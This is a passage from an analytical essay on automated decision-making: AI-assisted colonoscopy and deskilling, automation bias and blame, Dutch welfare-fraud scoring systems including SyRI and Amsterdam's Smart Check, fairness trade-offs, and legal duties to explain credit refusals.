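Several doctors wrote to the journal. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled over less of the screen when a program was running, as if they were waiting for its marks. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred to call the change "skill reallocation", because a doctor who can rely on a program to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. They also repeated a warning that if doctors in the randomised trials got worse at working unaided, the control groups did worse as a result, and the programs look more useful than they are.

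Two larger studies found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI program, then with one, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% and then fell to 36.3%, which was no different from the first figure after adjustment. Among the experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. The margin of error for the experienced doctors excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a modest one.

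The two studies tested different things, though, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the program by the last measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the program is gone, which would not help a hospital that intends to keep it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a centre in Japan that had installed a program in half of its examination rooms, so doctors there also worked both with and without it. Over three years, detection without the program did not decline, and the better doctors improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that it covers a single centre and that the program's developers were among the researchers.

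Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, read the Japanese figures differently. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings without the program and 0.7% with it, and Henry and East suspect that the program's marks draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. The *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts behind those percentages, 31 cancers against 16. It argues that cancers averaging 2 cm across are hard to overlook, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the matching had not captured. The percentages also seem to be shares of all growths found, which exaggerates the contrast because doctors found more small growths with the program. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the cancer rates per patient were about 1.3% and 0.7%. The counts of high-grade adenomas were similar, at 79 and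 72.

Henry and East's more general point does not depend on these numbers. A doctor's adenoma detection rate predicts how many of their patients later develop bowel cancer, probably because a high rate reflects thorough inspection. A program can raise the rate by marking tiny growths without making the inspection more thorough, and the rate is then a less reliable proxy. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that these programs reduce bowel cancers or deaths. The evidence of benefit is therefore weaker than in breast screening, where MASAI counted the cancers that screening missed. Zhou's hospital tried a program for three months, saw no improvement in detection and did not keep it.

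### Noticing that a result is wrong

Van de Sande and colleagues compare skill reallocation to what happened with calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when a program is unavailable or misleading. Preparing doctors for a misleading program is much harder than preparing them for an unavailable one. Everybody notices when a program is switched off, but when it misses a cancer, nothing appears on the screen, and the doctor will notice only if she was still searching for herself. By contrast, someone who uses a calculator can at least estimate whether the answer is about the right size.

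Accountability depends on the same ability. A radiologist might justify missing a cancer by saying that she saw a dense area and judged it harmless because it had looked the same two years earlier. Colleagues can dispute that, and she can learn from them. If she passed the image because the program gave it a score of 3 and marked nothing, nobody who could have noticed the error was looking for it. She still signed the report, but she has no judgement of her own to defend.

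The workload saving makes this more important, because most women in MASAI's program group had one reader instead of two. If that radiologist made a mistake by following the program, no second reader was there to disagree.

### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in Elish's version, which EPIC quotes, the person absorbs the blame and so protects "the integrity of the technological system". The blog Memex applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The Air France case is the closest to colonoscopy. In 2009 the autopilot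 disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely practised.

According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish objects in particular to the reassurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine, because shared control is messier than that. Ben Green made a similar criticism of human oversight in the courts.

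The comparison only partly fits a radiologist. She can take longer over an image, ask a colleague or call the woman back, and the very experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment reached the right answer in nearly half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. She may well deserve some blame for a miss. But she did not choose the program, the cut-off that left her reading alone, or the number of images she must read in a day, and an inquiry that examines only her reading will not address those decisions.

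Courts usually examine the doctor's conduct first. In the United States and England, a patient who sues over a missed cancer generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague, whether the doctor followed the program or overruled it. A doctor therefore cannot defend a mistake merely by showing that the program suggested it, and is not automatically negligent for ignoring a correct suggestion. The hospital often pays because it employs the doctor. The patient can also sue the manufacturer over a defective product, but it is difficult to prove a defect in a network whose workings nobody can interpret. A European Union directive of 2024 treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases, though only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Sweden's patient insurance compensates avoidable injuries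 without requiring proof that anyone was at fault, but it does not require anyone to explain the error.

A doctor who expects to be held solely responsible for a decision has a reason to agree with the machine. On the Science Media Centre's page, Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London asked readers to imagine an expert having to defend overruling an AI that turned out to be right. Agreeing could seem less risky, much as Kentucky's judges seem to have found it safer to follow a recommendation. But Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the hospital reviews the doctor's reasoning or only checks whether she departed from the score.

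### Reading first and seeing the machine's view second

Automation bias cannot affect a judgement that a doctor makes before seeing the machine's output. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result, and the program acted as a third reader. If its score passed a preset limit, the case went to a meeting for discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Screening with three readers did better than screening with the usual two.

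Another advantage of the arrangement is that it leaves a record. If a cancer turns up later, an inquiry can see what each radiologist thought, what score the program gave and what the meeting decided, and can judge each person on their own contribution, as Bovens recommends. The record would also protect a radiologist from blame for a mistake somebody else made at the meeting.

But two people still read every image, so the arrangement loses the saving in radiologists' time in MASAI that made the program attractive to hospitals short of radiologists. This trades efficiency for accountability, and a hospital could measure the trade. A version that takes less of their time would have one radiologist read unaided and call in a second only if she and the program disagreed. Even then, a radiologist who knows that a machine will check her work may look less carefully.

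Endoscopists can't easily work in this order, because they search for and remove growths during the same examination. Checking the program's output after their own search would mean taking the camera through the bowel twice. Van de Sande and colleagues instead propose regular practice with the program switched off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose the same for trainees. The evidence for this is mixed. The Polish doctors were in effect already doing it, since they performed 47% of their later examinations without the program, and detection fell in those examinations. The Japanese doctors also alternated, but their detection did not fall.

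RSNA's list of possible safeguards includes showing doctors how confident the program is. The program in Yan Chen's experiment already displayed a score beside each mark, and the readers still missed cancers that the program had missed. A confidence score can help a doctor spot a doubtful mark, but not a cancer that the program never marked.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit doctors' results with and without the program separately. Many hospitals already keep records they could use to start doing this. A single combined rate could rise for years while doctors' unaided detection fell, and the hospital would find out only when the program failed.

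## Searching for welfare fraud in the Netherlands

In the 2010s, Dutch officials who checked applications for childcare benefit received only a risk score, with no indication of what had raised it. The parents they investigated could not find out either, and many went into debt repaying money they had been entitled to. Breast-screening software, by contrast, marks the suspicious part of an image, so a radiologist knows where to look again.

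A court later struck down a second Dutch search for fraud, and journalists analyzed a third in detail. Amsterdam then built and abandoned a fourth, which is the most instructive because the city did nearly everything critics of such systems had asked for.

### A score without reasons

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement afterwards and reclaims any overpayment. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority, which runs the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" in 2013 to find applications likely to contain errors. When an application received a high score, the authority suspended the family's payments and sent the file to an official. Dutch nationality was one factor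 in the score, and applicants without it received higher scores.

The model was also self-learning, meaning it adjusted its scoring as results came in, without a programmer deciding on each change. This can go wrong when the results come from applications the model itself selected. Suppose one in ten applications from each of two groups contains an error, and officials check 200 from one group and 100 from the other. They will find about 20 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. A program that counts errors without allowing for the number of checks will raise the first group's scores, and officials will check that group even more. For years nobody outside the tax authority could find out whether its model had this flaw, because journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not obtain meaningful information about how it worked.

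The model was so complex that officials could not see which facts had produced a score, so they could not have told parents why it had selected them. But the tax authority also refused to say what was wrong with an application or which evidence was missing. Officials did not need to understand the model to point out a missing signature, for example, so this secrecy was not caused by the software.

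### How a missing signature became a debt

Most of the financial damage came from the rules that officials applied after the selection. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the authority used the €3,000 threshold solely to process thousands of requests faster.

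Poor families owed the most because they had received the most. If childcare cost €15,000 a year, a family on the highest benefit rate would have to repay €14,400 for a missing signature, and a family on the lowest rate about €5,000. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not anyone had cheated.

The University of Antwerp describes a separate program that detected mistakes in applications with extreme accuracy. It produced the first large group of victims because the law did not tolerate any mistake. As with the hospital program that predicted cost, better accuracy made the outcome worse. Demands averaged €27,500 to €30,000. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* describes a student with three children under six who received a bill for more than €100,000 and whose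 ordeal lasted nine years.

By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. The exact total is unknown, and neither figure separates parents the risk model selected from those the authority identified in other ways. Four advisory bodies had warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly put people in serious financial trouble. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

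### SyRI and the model a court could not check

Dutch public bodies had been linking their records for years. In a project that began in 2005, they compared the water consumption of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with what the recipients had declared about their living situations. From 2014 a law provided a formal basis for a broader system called Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI). The law allowed the system to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

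Municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority could jointly ask the minister of social affairs to run SyRI on their records. The ministry compared the linked files with a risk model and issued a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), the responsible agency might then examine the person's records, visit their home or hold a hearing to prepare sanctions.

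A coalition of civil society groups sued the state, and a trade union joined them. The government replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. But it refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that if it did, people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court said it therefore could not tell whether the government's description was correct. The court accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but noted that the law would have allowed them.

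The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life to prevent fraud, but the interference must be proportionate. The court held that a risk report had a significant effect even if no penalty followed, because it could stay on a register for two years and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The court could not conclude that the interference was proportionate, because it had not seen the model and the law had no other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. It declared that the law had no binding effect because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

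The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had falsely accused anybody. This mattered because, as Human Rights Watch (2020) points out, people under suspicion could hardly challenge an investigation without knowing how the model worked. The ruling also left the state options other than publishing everything. Giving full access only to an oversight body, as de Laat proposes, might have met much of the objection.

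### Opening Rotterdam's model

According to *Rotterdam Risk Score*, Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. The consultancy Accenture built the model that produced the scores. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, says in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* that it spent two years trying to obtain the training data, the model file and the code. With all three, outsiders can test the model on invented people. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the journalists got this material partly because city officials accidentally sent them some key information.

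The scores drew on people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* found that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city had never tested for such bias, according to Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have identified the biases before using the model by examining its categories and the history behind them. That seems right about the kind of bias, since nobody needs a model file to suspect that language skill might stand in for ethnicity. Finding out how much each fact affected the scores still required the file.

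Feathers writes that Rotterdam used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. This probably overstates its effect, because a high score led to an investigation, and Lighthouse itself reports that hundreds of people were investigated each year. Sources differ on whether the city stopped using the model in 2021 or only after the journalists published in 2023, so it is unclear how much their reporting achieved.

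### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own program, Smart Check, in 2019. Until 2007 the city had visited every welfare applicant at home. Since then, caseworkers had decided which applications to pass to investigators, who could request bank records, summon people to city hall and, in some cases, visit unannounced. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations.

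By one estimate, about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and caseworkers flagged about 7% of people for investigation. In every 1,000 cases, that means roughly 30 frauds and 70 investigations, so about 40 investigations would find no fraud even if the caseworkers missed none.

The city wrote down its goals for Smart Check before it had a working model. It wanted the system to reduce the number of investigations, raise the share of investigated people who were rejected, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than the caseworkers. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

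The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model of the same general type as the additive model for pneumonia. It used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

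They fitted the model to 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", though caseworkers normally flagged only 7% of people. The label also recorded an official's opinion, and the city admitted that it was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model fitted to past investigations would repeat past biases.

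Officials still made the final decisions. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would make the decision. Staff also received training and written instructions on avoiding automation bias.

### The council that said no

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council is a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that advises the city on behalf of people on welfare. Officials presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. The developers accepted some of its criticisms, cutting the number of facts in the model and removing age. But in March 2022 the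 council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications involved fraud.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council was too emotional about the benefits system ever to agree. He may have been right, but in its letter the council made the same kind of argument as the court in the SyRI case, which had asked whether the interference was proportionate to the aim. The city went ahead anyway. The council could influence the project's design but had no power to refuse it.

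### Which mistakes to share out equally

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had to choose a measure of fairness before it could decide whether the model was fair, and the choice made a large difference. Lighthouse published these figures for the original model.

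| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag on a Dutch person's application was more often a mistake. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label "investigation-worthy", and this difference is why the measures give opposite results.

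Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group have made serious errors, and 40 of 100 in another. A program catches 60% of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 30% of everyone else. In the first group it flags 36 people correctly and 12 wrongly, so 25% of its flags are mistakes. In the second it flags 24 correctly and 18 wrongly, so 43% are mistakes. The program has the same error rates for both groups, but its flags are less reliable in the second. Lighthouse Reports calls such conflicts mathematically guaranteed when the groups' true rates of serious error differ. That is a little too strong if only two measures have to match. The program could equalise both the share of people without serious errors whom it flags and the share of its flags that are mistakes, but only by catching a much smaller share of the first group's errors.

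The city chose to equalise the second measure in the table, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation was the main harm and that groups should bear it equally. This choice is defensible, and because the city stated it, others could object to it. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, thought that questions such as "What is bias?" belonged to politics. The city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

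### Reweighting the records

By the city's chosen measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city then measured its caseworkers in the same way. They instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

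To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in fitting it. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. Non-Western nationality was less closely associated with errors in the reweighted records, so facts correlated with having a non-Western nationality contributed less to the scores.

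After this, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the table's last measure grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Bias in such subgroups is also hard to detect, because five yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 32 groups. With 1,600 applicants, each group would average only 50, too few to detect anything but a very large bias.

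### The pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse. The Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application alongside the program, but Lighthouse says the program completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the pilot's results only with those of caseworkers in an earlier period, when the applicants might have been different.

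Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not tested for.

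The model probably flagged too many people because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The developers had fitted the model to data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The model was readable, so staff could see how much an applicant's assets or previous benefits added to the score, but this does not explain why the people wrongly flagged in 2023 differed from those in the earlier test.

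Chance may have contributed to the difference. Lighthouse gives the 22% figure without a margin of error. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both groups identically, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say the program was not discriminating, and 1,600 applications were probably too few for anyone to say more.

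### Why the city stopped

De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, it would have paid for itself in under three months. IJmker wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to people in person.

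Smart Check failed the tests that the city set for it, which was a good reason to stop. But the city went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised by either bias, since the council had always said that the existing process discriminated.

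In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. She would rather address the causes of fraud. De Zwart suggests changing the objective to finding people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake would then usually mean that the city sends an unnecessary letter, rather than putting someone under investigation.

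### Can opaque government be legitimate?

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that some systems of this kind would be objectionable even if they worked well. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do and understand. He judges the legitimacy of a public decision by its results and also by its procedure, so good results alone are not enough. His argument runs as follows:

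1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

One of Danaher's examples is a program that selects people for tax audits. He argues that citizens need to know more than that the program picks those most likely to evade tax, because a government that respects its citizens as equals must let them examine and criticise the factors behind the selection, though they don't need every technical detail.

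He also doubts the obvious remedies. A human reviewer cannot assess a model that nobody can interpret, and if experts can interpret it, everyone else must rely on them. This would replace the threat of rule by algorithm with a threat of rule by experts. Yet he does not want to dismantle these systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and might reduce human prejudice. He is somewhat pessimistic at the end, and offers no solution that he thinks would work alone.

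Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have these duties in the relevant sense, so the standards for judging human governments apply to them with less force. Critics of algocracy would then need different arguments.

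The SyRI judgment partly fits both Danaher's account and Volkov's, but it is closer to Volkov's. As in Danaher's audit example, the public knew what SyRI was for but not which factors it used. However, the court treated this secrecy as a problem because it left an interference with a right unjustified, and the court would have considered other safeguards.

In the childcare affair, parents lost the chance to contest decisions, and people without Dutch nationality lost equal treatment. Volkov can count both as violations that opacity caused or concealed. But neither philosopher's focus on opacity accounts for the harshest part of the affair, because the rule under which officials reclaimed everything over a missing signature was easy to understand. With a readable model, parents would have learned why officials had picked them, but they would still have owed the same debt.

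The Rotterdam case shows a practical weakness in Volkov's position. If opacity matters only when it leads to a violation, someone has to be able to discover the violation. In Rotterdam, that took journalists two years, and they depended on an official's mistake. So even a government that accepts Volkov's argument has good reason to open its models to inspection before anyone has proved a violation.

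Smart Check was readable, yet it may still have treated people unequally, which is the harm that matters to Volkov. The case also supports Danaher's worry about experts, because specialists approved the model after reviewing it, over the objections of the people who would live with the results. Danaher's first premise requires participation as well as understanding, and Amsterdam provided much more understanding than participation.

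The second part of Volkov's reply has little force in these cases because the algorithms did not hold office. A minister, a tax authority and two cities used them, and all had duties to the public. The Dutch systems also do not test Danaher's hardest case, since none of them clearly combined an opaque method with good results.

### Vendor, analyst, caseworker, minister

It can still be hard to hold people to their duties. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) explains this by treating automation as delegation. In the ideal case, a person hands a task to a machine, the machine serves her goals, and she understands how relying on it affects her beliefs. She then remains fully responsible for the result. The paper describes three ways real delegation falls short of this ideal, and all three occurred in the Netherlands.

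Acceptance through ignorance occurs when a user relies on a system without understanding it well enough to justify doing so. If asked why she was investigating a family, a Dutch official could truthfully have said only that the score was high, and nobody could reasonably have been satisfied with that answer.

Induced acceptance occurs when somebody else's goals are built into a tool that the user has little choice about using. Officials at the tax authority worked under a target to recover the costs of fraud detection, which had nothing to do with whether a particular parent had cheated. A caseworker who privately doubted a case could not change that target.

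The last is distributed responsibility, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In Rotterdam, Accenture built the model, analysts supplied records of earlier investigations, caseworkers acted on the scores and city leaders approved the arrangement. Loi and Spielkamp point out that the public is often entitled to answers only from the administration that uses a system. If the company that designed the system holds the explanation, the public gets a formal answer without substance.

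Under SyRI, the law made the minister responsible for processing the data, so everyone knew whom to ask, but the minister would not disclose the model. In the childcare affair, the whole cabinet resigned without telling any parent why the model had selected her. The journalist Jesse Frederik titled an article on the affair "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators" (in translation).

Loi and Spielkamp still hold people responsible, because delegating a task is itself something a person does. A city can answer for what it bought, an analyst for the label and the cut-off, a caseworker for the check she was supposed to make, and a minister for the rules and the targets. Loi and Spielkamp also distinguish openness to the public from openness to auditors, and value both.

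Amsterdam came closest to this division of responsibility. City staff built the model, and the city published the model's purpose and gave journalists several versions of it. When the city decided to stop, Groot Wassink defended the decision before an elected council. To protect applicants' privacy, the city ran Lighthouse's tests on the real records itself and returned only the totals. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but this arrangement gave outsiders far more information than a court had obtained about SyRI. The city council was in a weaker position than the journalists because it learned of the pilot too late to have a real say and never received an exact figure for the cost.

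## Refusing credit and having to say why

Dutch parents could lose their childcare benefit without learning what had raised their risk scores. American loan applicants have had more protection since the 1970s, when Congress required lenders to give reasons for rejecting them. That rule came long before lenders had models too complex to interpret. The question is how useful a stated reason is when such a model makes the decision.

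### The American duty

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to tell the applicant, and must either state its reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. It must name factors it actually used and include every principal one. The official commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

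These rules apply whether a clerk or a computer made the decision, but they require little detail. According to the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently or offering evidence that people who move often are worse at repaying loans.

### Finding the reasons in a score

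Suppose a lender uses this invented formula, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 20 × monthly income − 10 × debt + 4 × years at current address.

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant earns $3,000 a month, owes $2,000 and moved to her present address two years ago. She scores 60 − 20 + 8 = 48, so the lender refuses her.

To find the principal reason, the lender looks for the factors on which she fell furthest below an average. The commentary accepts either the average of people who just passed or the average of all applicants. The table shows her points beside both.

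| Points from | Income | Debt | Address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 60 | −20 | 8 | 48 |
| People who just passed (average) | 64 | −14 | 12 | 62 |
| All applicants (average) | 66 | −18 | 20 | 68 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost most on debt, where she is six points behind. Compared with all applicants, she lost most on her address, where she is 12 points behind. The lender could truthfully list either first in its letter. With three factors it might list them all, but a real formula can have dozens, and the choice of comparison then helps determine which four the applicant is told about.

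An opaque model has no separate points to compare. A common solution, borrowed from game theory, is to calculate Shapley values:

1. Start with the facts of a typical applicant and note the model's score.
2. Replace those facts one at a time with the refused applicant's facts, and record how much each replacement changes the score.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of replacement, and average the changes for each fact.

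The order matters because facts can interact. Suppose a model deducts 12 points only from people who have both high debt and a recent move. If the program puts in the applicant's debt first, the score doesn't change until it also puts in the address, so all 12 points are attributed to the move. In the opposite order, they are all attributed to the debt. Averaging the two orders assigns six points to each. With 20 facts there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so programs usually sample some of them or take shortcuts.

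Shapley values add up to the gap between the two scores, which makes them convenient for a letter, but they still depend on whom the lender treats as typical. The replacements can also produce people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's scores for them may mean very little.

### A withdrawn circular

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issued a circular on opaque models and confirmed in its announcement that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that this includes models so complex that the lender itself cannot accurately identify the reasons. A lender in that position would have to find another model. In a further circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders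 using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate.

The CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports the bureau's reasoning that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the compliance burden. The National Consumer Law Center, which keeps a copy of the circular, responded with a document on the "continued vitality" of the 67 withdrawn texts.

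The center has a good argument, because an agency cannot repeal a statute by withdrawing its commentary on it. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and an appendix to the regulation states that ticking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough. But the circular stated explicitly that complexity does not excuse a lender from giving those reasons. Without it, a lender has somewhat more room to argue that it does, and less reason to expect the bureau to object.

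### When a score is a decision

European law addresses this through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 15, people can also demand meaningful information about the logic of such a decision.

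SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered these scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). OQ, the woman who brought the case, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

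The German court that heard OQ's case saw that she might be unable to get an explanation from anyone. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain it to her, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It seems that Bovens's problem of many hands can arise even when only two organisations are involved.

The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes this as the court's first interpretation of Article 22. The commentary *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* points out that a bank employee had made the final decision to refuse the loan. The judges cared about how much the score counted in practice, so a formal human decision did not settle the matter.

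That seems right, given how seldom human reviewers corrected the scores in the hospital programme. But "draws strongly" is a vague test. One way to apply it is to count how often a lender approves people with bad scores. If it approves two in 100, the score is in effect the decision. If it approves 40, the staff are evidently weighing something else, and anyone who wants an explanation should ask them. The CJEU also sent the case back to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring.

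### A phone contract for €10 a month

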